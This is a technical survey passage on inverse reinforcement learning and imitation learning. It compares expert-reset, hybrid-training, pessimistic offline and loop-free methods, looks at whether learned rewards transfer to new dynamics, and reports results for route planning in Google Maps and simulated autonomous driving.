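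However, an error of 0.1 is too large to guarantee a good policy. MMDP's loss can be as large as εT², which is 250 points when T = 50. An episode of that length can lose at most 50 points if each step earns between 0 and 1. Limiting the loss to 5 points requires ε = 0.002, which raises the total to 6.25 trillion interactions. That is 180 times less than 2⁵⁰, but the logarithmic factor, about 70 in this tree, removes much of that advantage. At T = 100, the same calculation favors MMDP by more than ten orders of magnitude.

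MMDP trains and stores one policy per step, which is impractical for long episodes. Swamy and colleagues did not run it in their experiments because the episodes could last 1,000 steps. Their second algorithm, NRMM (no-regret moment matching), trains a single policy. Each rollout starts at a random point on an expert trajectory, takes one random action, and follows the current policy to the end of the episode. This gives an estimate of Q for the starting state and that action, and NRMM fits the policy to the estimates from all rounds so far. Each round has the same interaction bound as one step of MMDP, but the number of rounds depends on the problem.

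NRMM learns the reward from complete learner trajectories, although its training rollouts start partway through an episode. Swamy and colleagues prove, for two simple cases, that complete trajectories give less noisy estimates than partial rollouts. If the rewards at different steps are independent with variance σ², the variance of the estimate is 2Tσ² for complete trajectories and T(T − 1)σ² for partial ones. With T = 100, that is 200σ² versus 9,900σ². However, the learner has to collect the complete trajectories separately.

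Both algorithms have primal and dual versions. Resets to expert states work in a dual algorithm too, although an early draft of the paper wrongly concluded that they would not. The concern was that a search started from the expert's states is only guaranteed to find a policy about as good as those that visit similar states, and the best policy for a proposed reward may visit different ones. The final version points out that a dual algorithm needs only a policy that does about as well as the expert. Ren and colleagues later generalized this argument.

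### Mixing in ordinary starts

Resets make the search easier but can hide early mistakes, which is why the εT² bound returns. For the CLIFF policy that steps off at the start in 10% of episodes, only one training rollout in 1,000 contains a fall if every rollout begins at a random point on the expert's path. A batch of 50 rollouts then has about a 5% chance of containing a fall.

FILTER (fast inverted loop training via expert resets) starts each rollout from an expert state with probability α and from an ordinary starting state otherwise. With α = 1 it is NRMM, and with α = 0 it is close to ordinary IRL. With α = 0.5, about 5% of rollouts in the CLIFF example contain a fall, so a batch of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one fall.

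Swamy and colleagues prove that the best policy from a run of FILTER satisfies

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ min( ε · T², ε_RL · T )

where ε is the average error on rollouts from expert states and ε_RL is the average error on ordinary episodes. Mixing therefore restores the linear bound if the learner also gets ε_RL down. The theorem doesn't say how quickly that happens for a given α, and Swamy and colleagues explain that a small error on a mixture of starts doesn't easily translate into a useful bound for either kind of start. One natural schedule begins with α = 1, to find a reasonable policy quickly, and lowers it over time. In their tests, this did no better than a constant 0.5.

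Starting from an expert state also requires a simulator that can be set to any state. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot learning a backflip, since nobody can place the robot in midair halfway through the flip. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* showed that even in simulation, the expert's states can be the wrong places to practice if the learner can't copy the expert. However, FILTER's resets use only the expert's states, so it can work with demonstrations that don't record actions.

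### Training on the expert's transitions

Ren and colleagues avoid resets in the real environment through *hybrid training*, which updates the learner on a mixture of its own data and the expert's. Their first algorithm, HyPE (hybrid policy emulation), fits its critic to both kinds of data. Suppose the lane-keeping car has always run off the road at a sharp bend. The demonstrations contain transitions through the bend, and the current reward function assigns them high rewards. Even before the car first gets around the bend, the critic can therefore learn that entering it at the expert's speed leads to a high return.

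If its inner loop uses an existing hybrid algorithm called HyQ for M iterations, HyPE's loss is at most of order

T²/√M + T · Reg_f(N)/N

Ignoring constants, keeping the first term below T takes about T² iterations, or 10,000 when T = 100. Keeping it below a fixed number of points takes a number of iterations proportional to T⁴. The guarantee also assumes that the class of possible critics can represent the updates to its own estimates, and that the environment has a fairly simple structure. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that HyPE's efficiency depends on the hybrid algorithm inside it and on whether such assumptions hold.

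Their second algorithm, HyPER (hybrid policy emulation with resets), learns a model of the environment's dynamics. Each round updates the reward, fits the model to a mixture of learner and expert transitions, and then improves the policy inside the model. The model can be set to any state, so HyPER can start simulated rollouts from the expert's states even if the real robot can't be put in them. HyPER needs the real environment only to run the resulting policy and record how it behaves.

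HyPER's loss is at most

(ε_π + 2√ε_M) · T² + T · Reg_f(N)/N

where ε_π is the average error of the policy search and ε_M is the average error of the model. The square root makes this demanding. When T = 100, holding the model's contribution to 10 points requires ε_M to be at most 0.00000025. As with HyPE, the factor T² multiplies errors that further training can reduce, but HyPER has to get the dynamics right as well as the policy.

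| Method | What it takes from the demonstrations for policy search | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| FILTER | states | in the environment |
| HyPE | complete transitions | none |
| HyPER | complete transitions | in the learned model |

Ren and colleagues recommend FILTER if the environment allows resets, HyPER if its dynamics can be modeled well, and HyPE otherwise. HyPER could be especially useful for a household robot with many tasks in the same kitchen, because the same dynamics model would work for all of them. The methods can also be combined.

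### Distrusting unfamiliar actions

Including expert data in the updates may not stop unnecessary exploration. In the tree, the demonstrations show that the leftmost path is good but contain nothing about the others. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm might still try those paths to learn that they are worthless. Wu and colleagues therefore replace it with *offline reinforcement learning*, which is designed to learn from a fixed dataset. Such algorithms are usually *pessimistic*, meaning they give a low value to actions the data don't cover.

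In one formulation, the critic picks the Q-function that rates the current policy as low as possible relative to the recorded actions, while staying consistent with the recorded transitions and rewards. The policy then picks actions that do well even under this estimate. In the tree, the data never contain a right turn, so the critic gives right turns the lowest value the reward range allows. The learner therefore goes left at every fork without having tried going right.

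A learner that is pessimistic about everything outside the demonstrations would not learn how to recover from a mistake. Wu and colleagues address this by rolling out the policy after each round and adding the rollouts to the dataset. They also use these rollouts to update the reward, so the method is still on-policy imitation. They note that pessimism may be wrong if the learner can't reproduce the expert, because the learner may then need a different route to the same goal.

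### Results on locomotion tasks

Swamy and colleagues tested FILTER on three simulated running tasks and two versions of a large maze. For the running tasks, they trained experts by reinforcement learning and gave every learner 25 demonstrations. To keep BC from matching the expert, they sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one, but not the expert's in the demonstrations. Over ten runs per method, FILTER found strong policies with far fewer interactions than a well-tuned adversarial baseline on four of the five tasks.

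Setting α to 0.5 worked better than setting it to 1 for running. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the learner has to accelerate from a standstill before it can match the expert's gait, and it can only practice accelerating from ordinary starts. The version they ran departs from the theory by updating the policy on every state in a rollout, not only the first, which could weaken the guarantee by a factor of T.

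Ren and colleagues compared HyPE and HyPER with FILTER and four other methods on Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, again with random disturbances but this time using 64 demonstrations. HyPE and HyPER needed the fewest interactions to approach the expert's performance, and their lead grew on the harder tasks. HyPER was limited to 150,000 environment steps, while the model-free methods were allowed a million. FILTER was less efficient, perhaps because it uses the expert's states but not its actions.

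On Hopper, HyPER used fewer real steps than HyPE but more computation. Its settings specify 30 policy updates per real step, or 4.5 million over the run, compared with about a million for HyPE. The extra computation is worthwhile if the interactions take place on a real robot, but it may not be if they take place in a fast simulator.

With only five demonstrations, HyPE was still the fastest of the model-free IRL methods, but HyPER did poorly. Ren and colleagues suspect that five trajectories are too few to learn an accurate model, and suggest adding other recordings of the same robot.

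Wu and colleagues' results show the effect of expert data more directly, because they ran the same IRL algorithm on four locomotion tasks with and without the expert's transitions in its training buffer. With the transitions, its average performance reached 90% of the expert's on all four tasks, after 140 to 299 rounds. Without them, it reached that level on only one task, after 331 rounds instead of 299, although the runs on the other three tasks also stopped at different points.

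They then kept the expert data and compared an ordinary inner loop, soft actor-critic (SAC), with four offline algorithms. The table shows how many rounds each needed to stay at or above 90% of the expert's performance for five rounds in a row:

| Inner-loop algorithm | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| CQL | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
| IQL | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
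| AWAC | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

The offline algorithms were faster than SAC in 14 of 16 cases, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. The two exceptions were IQL and LB-SAC on HalfCheetah, and no algorithm was the fastest on every task. Each average comes from only three or four runs, and Wu and colleagues tuned the offline algorithms' learning rates until the runs converged. Algorithms that learned quickly from a fixed dataset with a known reward also tended to learn quickly inside IRL (correlation 0.61). A designer could therefore use ordinary offline tests as a rough guide to which algorithm will be fast, although LB-SAC was among the fastest on HalfCheetah in those tests and slower than SAC on the same task inside IRL.

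### Results in mazes

The mazes are a better test of exploration because the simulated robot must both walk and find its way. Swamy and colleagues reported that, among methods without reward information, FILTER achieved the best results to date in the large maze. They used α = 1 because exploration there is so hard. They also cloned the expert for 10,000 steps before IRL began and drew about half of the training batches from the expert's data. Their baseline had the same advantages, so the comparison measures only what resets add to these other uses of expert data.

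Ren and colleagues tested the expert's states and transitions separately and together on the same maze. FILTER without expert transitions in its updates scored zero, as did the other interactive baselines. HyPE without resets scored above zero but below BC. HyPE with resets beat BC, so the expert's states and transitions were more useful together than either was alone.

HyPER also beat BC, without resets in the real environment, and matched BC's score with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets needed. It started its simulated rollouts near the end of the expert's path and gradually moved the starting points toward the beginning, much as MMDP does, but with a single policy. The interaction count excludes the 80,000 recorded maze transitions on which Ren and colleagues first trained HyPER's model. Smaller samples of 10,000 or 25,000 transitions left some regions with very little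 data.

In a smaller maze used by Wu and colleagues, IRL with CQL in the inner loop reached 97% of the expert's performance, compared with 74% for BC and 21% for SAC, even though SAC also trained on expert data. This supports the argument that expert data alone may not prevent wasted exploration.

A second test checked whether pessimism made the learner less robust. In HalfCheetah, a random action replaced the learner's choice 1% of the time. CQL, the pessimistic offline algorithm, reached 107% of the expert's performance, SAC 100% and BC 78%. CQL was no less robust than SAC, so pessimism did not undo the benefit of the rollouts. Since SAC also matched the expert, CQL's advantage over BC in this test probably came from interaction rather than pessimism.

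### Later tests and extensions

FILTER and HyPE have since become baselines for newer methods. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* ran both on eight simulated control tasks with 10 or 20 demonstrations each. Its own method, CoPT-AIL, clones the expert from the demonstrations before the loop begins, then uses the cloned policy as the initial policy and the logarithm of that policy's action probabilities as the initial reward.

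The second step makes sense if the expert maximizes reward plus entropy. In that case,

log π_E(a | s) = r(s, a) + average of V(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state and V includes the entropy term. When these values are added up over an episode, the V terms cancel on average, except at the starting state. The difference in return between any two policies is therefore the same under log π_E as under the true reward. The learner doesn't know π_E, but the cloned policy approximates it, at least near the expert's states.

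This also helps explain why starting from a cloned policy had helped so little in earlier experiments. The paper's theory separates the effects of a poor starting policy and a poor starting reward, and cloning the policy addresses only the first. In the paper's experiments, cloning the policy alone was about as slow as starting from scratch and was unstable on two tasks. Cloning both the policy and the reward made learning faster and more stable.

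CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as FILTER and HyPE on all eight tasks. The comparison is not entirely even, because CoPT-AIL's policy network had 1,024 units per layer and theirs had 256. Each result also averages only three runs. The theoretical guarantee requires that the cloned policy visit no state much more often than the expert does, which rules out cases like CLIFF.

Two papers also report improvements over HyPE. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025), which uses a learned model of the environment, reports better performance and sample efficiency on three locomotion tasks. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) tested HyPE on two tasks with only one demonstration and found that a version using the paper's own exploration method did clearly better. Methods in this family need fewer interactions because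 they keep the learner near the expert's data, and a single trajectory may not provide enough data for this to work well.

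## Methods that remove the inner loop

Expert data can shorten the policy search, but the learner still has to repeat it after each reward update. Several methods remove this separate search. Most of them use the fact that, in entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, a single Q-function determines both a policy and a reward for which that policy is optimal. Some of these methods can also train on demonstrations alone, but then the learner doesn't observe where its own actions lead.

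### One function in place of two

With an entropy term, IRL looks for the reward r that maximizes

E_expert[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] − max over π: [ J(π, r) + H(π) ] − penalty(r)

The maximum over π is the inner loop, and the penalty keeps the rewards from growing without limit. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, made Q the unknown instead of r. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The best policy for a given Q is a softmax, π_Q(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a).
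2. Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the average V of the next state s′. The reward is therefore r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − average of V(s′).
3. The policy π_Q is optimal for r_Q, and its score, including entropy, is V at the starting state. The maximum over π is therefore the average of V(s₁).

Substituting these into the first formula leaves a problem in Q alone:

max over Q: E_expert[ Σₜ r_Q(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E[ V(s₁) ] − (1/4α) · E_expert[ Σₜ r_Q(sₜ, aₜ)² ]

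The last term is the penalty that Garg and colleagues used most, and a smaller α makes it stronger. Their version also discounts later steps slightly. They prove that, for a given policy, each reward corresponds to exactly one Q, and that the objective has a single peak if Q can take any value at each state and action. The second result is not guaranteed when Q is a neural network. The change adds about 15 lines of code to a standard soft Q-learning program.

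With continuous actions such as steering angles, the sum in V becomes an integral that the program usually can't compute. IQ-Learn then trains a second network to approximate the softmax policy and alternates between updating the two networks. Both networks are trained on the same objective, but the method needs policy updates again.

### IQ-Learn with and without rollouts

The term E[V(s₁)] seems to need only starting states, but Garg and colleagues found that estimating it from those alone led to overfitting. They spread it over whole trajectories instead, using the fact that V(s₁) equals the sum of V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) over an episode. In the offline mode, those trajectories are the expert's. The V(sₜ₊₁) terms then cancel, and the objective before the penalty becomes

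Σₜ [ Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ) ] = Σₜ log π_Q(aₜ | sₜ)

This is BC with log loss. Offline IQ-Learn differs from BC only in the penalty, which uses the recorded next states and so gives the learner some information about the dynamics, but only for transitions the expert made. In the fork example, the offline objective doesn't depend on Q at the junction X, so the learner gets no more guidance there than a cloned policy does.

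In the online mode, half of each training batch comes from the learner's own rollouts. Because of discounting, training then also lowers V at the states the learner reached, including those that appear in no demonstration.

Garg and colleagues tested the online mode on simulated running tasks with one demonstration each:

| Task | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
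| Ant | 2,299 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

On Atari games with 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn converged in about 300,000 steps, while ordinary Q-learning methods need more than a million. Offline, it beat BC and needed only one demonstration to match the expert on Acrobot, where the learner must swing the free end of a two-link pendulum above a target height. These results don't show what interaction added, because IQ-Learn was tested with and without interaction on different tasks, and the comparison on the running tasks left out BC.

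Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, give a theoretical reason to doubt that the change of variables alone gets past BC's limits. Without the entropy term and the penalty, IQ-Learn's objective is

E_expert[ Q(s, a) − Q(s, π) ]

This is U₂, the error that compares Q-values on the expert's states, and its guarantee is εT². Moulin and colleagues point out that solving for the policy first leaves a function of Q that is not smooth, which is why IQ-Learn relies heavily on regularization. Their offline method, SPOIL, changes the policy in small steps and picks the worst-case Q in each round.

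SPOIL's guarantee holds however complicated the expert is, but it requires the learner's class to contain the Q-function of every policy. This is a much stronger assumption than containing only the expert's Q-function, and Viano and colleagues proved that offline learning can fail under the weaker assumption. In an artificial problem with 500 states, 1,000 actions and only seven features, SPOIL imitated both a simple expert and a neural-network expert well, while BC did much worse on the neural-network expert. On three small control tasks, SPOIL and IQ-Learn performed about equally, and SPOIL beat BC. Knowing that the environment has a simple structure can therefore partly replace interaction, though Moulin and colleagues expect BC to do better when the policy is simpler than the environment.

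### ValueDICE and the missing benefit of interaction

ValueDICE came two years before IQ-Learn. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, set out to make the learner's state-action distribution match the expert's without fresh rollouts for every update. The usual formula for the mismatch contains an average over the learner's distribution. They replaced the function inside it with the difference between a new function ν at one step and ν at the next. Added up over an episode, the differences cancel except at the start:

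max over π, min over ν: log E_expert[ exp( ν(s, a) − γν(s′, a′) ) ] − (1 − γ) · E[ ν(s₁, a₁) ]

Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and the policy π picks a′ and a₁. At its optimum, ν(s, a) adds up the log ratio of how often the learner and the expert visit each of the coming states and actions, and is higher where the learner visits more often. It therefore acts as a critic, and the policy can improve by choosing actions with low ν. ValueDICE needs no separate reinforcement learning algorithm, but unlike IQ-Learn it still trains two networks against each other.

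The formula uses only demonstrations and starting states. For online use, Kostrikov and colleagues mix in 10% of the learner's past experience so the policy can learn to return to the expert's path. In *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (2021), Sun, Mahajan and colleagues object that mixing changes the matching problem and that the logarithm outside the average biases the gradients. Kostrikov and colleagues had acknowledged the bias but found it harmless in practice, and they show that the expert's policy is still the best solution after mixing.

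With one demonstration, ValueDICE matched or beat DAC, a version of GAIL that reuses old rollouts, on every running task but one. It also beat BC when trained without interaction, which is surprising because an offline method has no information about states outside the demonstrations.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, attributed the gap between ValueDICE and behavioral cloning (BC) to overfitting. ValueDICE regularized its policy network and performed poorly without that regularization. When they added a small penalty on large network weights to BC and made its policy deterministic, BC also nearly matched the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues had regularized BC too, but with a stochastic policy, which Li and colleagues found hurt its performance.

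Li and colleagues then compared ValueDICE's learning curves with and without interaction, given one complete demonstration. The curves looked much the same, so the rollouts contributed almost nothing. This is partly because the tasks have almost deterministic dynamics and their episodes start in nearly the same state, so a policy that copies one complete trajectory stays on it and never needs to recover.

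A harder test used ten demonstrations, keeping only every twentieth step. ValueDICE failed even though it could interact with the environment, while DAC succeeded. Both methods are designed to match the same distributions, so Li and colleagues attribute the failure to ValueDICE's optimization, in particular its lack of the slowly updated copy of the critic that DAC uses for stability.

### A discriminator that contains the policy

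*Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (ASAF) keeps the discriminator and removes the reinforcement learning. It starts from the special discriminator of Finn and colleagues, p/(p + q), but computes p from a trainable policy π̃ instead of a reward. Both p and q contain the same transition probabilities, which cancel:

D(τ) = Πₜ π̃(aₜ | sₜ) / ( Πₜ π̃(aₜ | sₜ) + Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) )

Each round has three steps:

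1. Roll out the current policy π.
2. Adjust π̃ until D separates the expert's trajectories from the new rollouts as well as possible.
3. Copy π̃ into π.

The discriminator is optimal when π̃ gives the expert's action probabilities, so training the discriminator also trains the policy. According to the paper, this halves the implementation work and computation that adversarial imitation requires.

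ASAF needs fresh rollouts in every round, but it learns less from them than ordinary IRL does. Suppose the car has a separate probability for each turn at the junction X. Rollouts through X count as the learner's whether they go to L or R, and nothing in the loss systematically favors the turn to L the way a reward on L would. The paper argues that ASAF avoids compounding errors because it trains on generated trajectories as well as the expert's, but in this example any recovery from X would have to come from how the network generalizes.

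On small control tasks with ten demonstrations, ASAF quickly reached the expert's performance and stayed there, while the performance of GAIL and two other methods occasionally dropped. Classifying whole trajectories worked poorly on the running tasks, where each update needs several long episodes. A version that classifies single steps did well on all four of them, but it assumes that the learner and the expert visit the same states, which is false until imitation has succeeded. In Pommerman, a game in which players lay bombs, all versions of ASAF beat GAIL, but so did plain BC, which uses no rollouts. This weakens the case that rollouts produced ASAF's advantage there.

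### A cloned policy as the reward

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, keep a reinforcement learning stage but get its reward from cloning instead of an adversarial game. Their method, CSIL, first clones the expert and then defines

r(s, a) = α · [ log π_BC(a | s) − log p(a | s) ]

where α is now the weight on entropy and p is a reference policy, such as one that picks every action equally often. CoPT-AIL later used a similar reward to start an adversarial loop.

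Suppose the car has two actions, and in familiar states the cloned policy picks the expert's action 90% of the time. With α = 1, the reward is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for that action and −1.61 for the other, for an average of 0.37 per step. On the shoulder, where there are no demonstrations, the cloned policy should fall back on p, so every action gets zero reward. The car can get positive rewards again by steering back into its lane, and the policy can learn how to do this from rollouts.

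With the original entropy weight, however, the cloned policy is already optimal for this reward, because the penalty for departing from p exactly cancels the 0.37. CSIL therefore uses a separate weight for the refinement stage. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty is about 0.04, so returning to the lane is worth at least 0.33 per step.

The reward is also only as reliable as the cloned policy's uncertainty estimates. An ordinary network can assign high probability to the wrong actions on the shoulder and so reward the car for staying there. Watson and colleagues therefore designed networks that return to p away from the data. They report stable learning with little tuning, including on tasks with camera images. The refinement can use new rollouts or recorded data, but only new rollouts let the learner test its own policy.

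### Training times of newer methods

Some recent work shortens the inner loop without removing it. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) builds on ML-IRL, which alternates one round of policy improvement with one reward update. It adds a reward update that can't make the demonstrations less likely if the policy is computed exactly.

Chen and colleagues remove the alternation with LFIRL (loop-free IRL), which runs each of its stages once on fixed data. It starts from a cloned diffusion policy, which gives the direction in which to change an action to make it more like the expert's. If the expert maximizes reward plus entropy, the same direction also increases Q. LFIRL fits a Q-function to these directions, which determines Q up to one unknown number per state. It chooses those numbers so that the implied rewards are small and Q is zero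 after an episode ends. Finally, it computes the reward as Q minus the next state's value.

The table gives running times in hours for the same number of training steps, with LFIRL's cloning stage included:

| Task | AIRL | IQ-Learn | ValueDICE | LFIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 1.38 | 6.88 | 4.66 | 0.43 |
| Large maze | 6.88 | 10.88 | 5.17 | 1.80 |
| Kitchen tasks | 9.55 | 13.72 | 5.91 | 1.87 |
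| Pushing a T-shaped block | 1.57 | 8.55 | 5.30 | 0.62 |
| Turning a pen | 4.83 | 14.88 | 4.71 | 1.71 |

Although IQ-Learn has a simpler objective, it took longer per step than AIRL, which has the full adversarial loop, on all five tasks. These tasks all have continuous actions, so IQ-Learn had to train a separate policy network. Time per step also doesn't reflect IQ-Learn's main advantage, which is that it may need fewer steps.

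LFIRL's times cover only recovering the reward. Chen and colleagues then ran ordinary reinforcement learning to get a maze or kitchen policy from it. LFIRL also uses recorded trajectories from a reference policy, such as one that acts at random. Someone has to collect those, but LFIRL uses no rollouts of the policy it is learning.

### Whether the reward works elsewhere

A designer who only wants a policy for the training environment can ignore the reward. Reusing the reward in another environment raises a further problem, because Q depends on the training environment's dynamics and r_Q can inherit that dependence.

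Suppose an expert turns left at a fork 90% of the time because the destination is that way. One Q-function that fits this behavior is Q = log π_E. V is then zero everywhere, and the reward is −0.1 for turning left and −2.3 for turning right. If roadworks swap the two roads, this reward is still higher for turning left, while a reward for reaching the destination would make turning right the better choice. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that IQ-Learn's rewards depend on the dynamics and can't simply be moved to another environment.

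They also report a correlation of 0.99 between the recovered and true rewards on Hopper, but Chen and colleagues measured an average of 0.53 for IQ-Learn on their six tasks, compared with 0.66 for AIRL and 0.77 for LFIRL. These correlations don't establish whether a reward will transfer to another environment. Two rewards can correlate poorly and still favor the same policy, and a high correlation in one environment may not hold in another.

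IRL with an inner loop has the same difficulty. Skalse and Abate prove that for a wide class of models of behavior, no method can guarantee that a learned reward still gives the right optimal policies when the dynamics change, even slightly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found the same pattern in experiments. When all the dynamics revealed the same information about the reward, IRL, GAIL and BC, each trained under one set of dynamics, did about as well as a method that chose among several. As the dynamics became more diverse, the three increasingly stalled.

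One response is to let the reward depend only on the state, so that it can't score the left turn itself. Garg and colleagues give a version of IQ-Learn that does this without needing the expert's actions. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies when such rewards are *disentangled*, meaning they lead to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics considered. Whether they are disentangled depends on the dynamics of the training environment.

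*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) allows rewards that depend on actions but requires more information from the designer. Its method, GenPQR, clones the expert and starts from the same reward as CoPT-AIL, log π_BC, which is enough to compare policies if the dynamics and the discount stay the same. For other uses, one number per state remains unknown, and the designer can determine it by specifying one reward per state, for instance that doing nothing earns zero. GenPQR then evaluates a single fixed policy by regression, with no policy search, to recover the full reward. If the designer's assumption is wrong, the recovered reward still explains the expert's behavior in the original environment but may be misleading in a new one. LFIRL's preference for small rewards also selects a single reward, but this preference is a convention and provides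 no evidence about what the expert wanted.

Even with the correct reward, a learner must still find a policy that earns it under new dynamics. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats recovering the reward and finding that policy together, offline, for two environments that share a reward. For finite classes of candidate functions, it proves bounds on how much return the resulting policy can lose in the new environment.

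## Route planning, driving and robots

How hard it is to find out where an action leads depends heavily on the task. A navigation program can look up a turn on a map, while a self-driving car usually has to practice in a simulator. Robots fall between the two, since a failed grasp often wastes only time.

### Routes computed on a map

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, used IRL to learn which routes people prefer. Each of the road graph's roughly 200 million states is a road segment, and each action is a turn onto the next one. The demonstrations came from two weeks of trips by people using navigation, with 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation.

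In route planning, a given turn always leads to the same road, so a program can calculate how often the current policy would use each road, and nobody has to drive the learner's routes. Ziebart and colleagues' method works this way.

On a large map, the backward pass needs many steps because it spreads values outward from the destination one segment at a time, and the program has to repeat those steps as the rewards change. Barnes and colleagues start the pass from better values by first running Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast way to find the best single route, from every segment to the destination. This made training 16% faster without reducing accuracy.

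Their main algorithm, RHIP (receding horizon inverse planning), uses the computationally demanding randomizing policy only for the first H steps and assumes that the driver follows the best single route after that. With H = 10, training was 70% faster than with the original method, and the routes were slightly more accurate. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may also weigh nearby options carefully and approximate the rest of the trip.

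They also shrank the graph by merging each segment that has only one exit into the next segment and splitting the junctions with the most exits, which made training 2.7 times faster. They then divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. The global model still took 1.4 GPU-years to train.

Barnes and colleagues report that the highest-reward route exactly matched the driver's on 49.6% of validation trips worldwide, compared with 42.8% for travel time plus hand-tuned penalties, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, which they could test only in some regions, the gain was 24.1%. The drivers were using navigation at the time, so its suggestions may have influenced their routes.

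Results from nine test cities show where the gain came from:

| Method | Reward | Exact matches, driving |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned penalties | travel time plus penalties | 42.7% |
| RHIP | weighted sum of road features | 45.5% |
| RHIP | separate term for every link in the graph | 49.3% |
| RHIP | neural network plus separate terms | 50.3% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | neural network plus separate terms | 50.1% |

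Most of the improvement came from the more detailed reward, and the faster planning mainly made that reward practical to train. The reward's separate terms can also correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, and the model learned a large positive term that canceled the error.

Barnes and colleagues did not compare IRL with BC. Since the road graph is deterministic, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result suggests that maximum entropy IRL gets no more information from the trips than BC restricted to policies that some reward explains. But that restriction is very useful here, because the same rewards work for every destination. A reward table needs one entry per state and action, while a table of cloned actions must be repeated for each of up to 200 million destinations.

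A reward is also faster to use than a cloned policy. The program can calculate the reward once for every link, store the results and run an ordinary route search for each request. A cloned policy would have to run at every turn of every requested route, which Barnes and colleagues consider too slow for many online services.

### Cars in a simulator

A driving policy needs a simulator to learn what happens when a car drifts toward a cyclist, because a road map doesn't show this. One early study applied GAIL to recorded highway traffic. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), GAIL produced more realistic lane keeping and car following than BC, especially in longer rollouts.

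Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, applied adversarial imitation to driving in dense city traffic. They used 10 million ten-second recordings from Waymo's vehicles in San Francisco, covering more than 100,000 miles. For each recording, the simulator supplied the map, the traffic lights, the starting scene and the movements of other road users.

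It also supplied a simple rule for the car's own motion, in which each action is an offset that the simulator adds to the car's current state. Because the rule's derivative is known, the discriminator's gradient can pass back through the rollout to the actions that caused a problem, unlike in ordinary GAIL. This version is called model-based GAIL (MGAIL). The rule ignores the physical limits of a real car, which would need a separate controller to carry out the planned movements.

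Bronstein and colleagues compared BC, MGAIL and a combination of the two losses on 82,198 test segments. Each policy received the route it was supposed to follow. A segment counted as a success if the car stayed on the route and on the road without a collision:

| Policy | Success | Collision | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 94.2% | 4.60% | 0.75% |
| MGAIL | 97.5% | 1.20% | 0.77% |
| MGAIL and BC | 98.2% | 0.77% | 0.37% |
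| Recorded driving | 98.6% | 0.05% | 0.26% |

Training on rollouts cut collisions by about three quarters, and adding the behavioral cloning loss reduced them further. The combined policy reached 99.6% of the recorded driving's success rate, but this overstates its safety. Most failures in the recorded driving were departures from the route, and the combined policy collided about 15 times as often.

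### Other road users that do not react

In these tests, the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements. That works well as long as the policy drives roughly as the expert did. If the policy turns right where the expert went straight, a recorded car may run into it, because that car won't brake in response.

Bronstein and colleagues tested this by giving the policies routes that differed from the expert's. On the same 18,593 starting scenes, the combined policy's collision rate rose from 0.67% on the expert's route to 4.41% on the new one, while BC's rose from 4.94% to 11.09%. These rates include collisions caused by the simulator's errors as well as the policies'.

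To reduce the simulator's share, they replaced eight nearby road users in each scene with learned policies that react to the car. They ran this test on 4,406 busy scenes, again with new routes:

| Collision rate | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 32.3% | 17.2% |
| MGAIL | 15.7% | 9.5% |
| MGAIL and BC | 14.1% | 7.3% |

About half of the combined policy's collisions disappeared without any change to the policy. The order of the three methods stayed the same, so the advantage of training on rollouts doesn't depend on the unrealistic traffic. The lower rates could still be wrong, because simulated drivers would hide some of the car's mistakes if they gave way more readily than real ones. Bronstein and colleagues left training alongside reactive traffic to future work and didn't test the policy in a real car.

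Igl, Kim and colleagues (2022) presented the reactive drivers in *Symphony*. These policies have an unusual advantage because they will be used in the simulator itself, so they only need to drive like humans there, without transferring to a real road.

Igl and colleagues trained policies on 1.1 million 30-second segments and on a smaller public dataset. They ran ten-second simulations in which the learned policies controlled two vehicles and the rest replayed their recordings. A vehicle controlled by a BC policy collided in 16.7% of segments, compared with 5.3% for MGAIL. The collision rate in the recordings was 1.0%, partly because of errors in the perception data.

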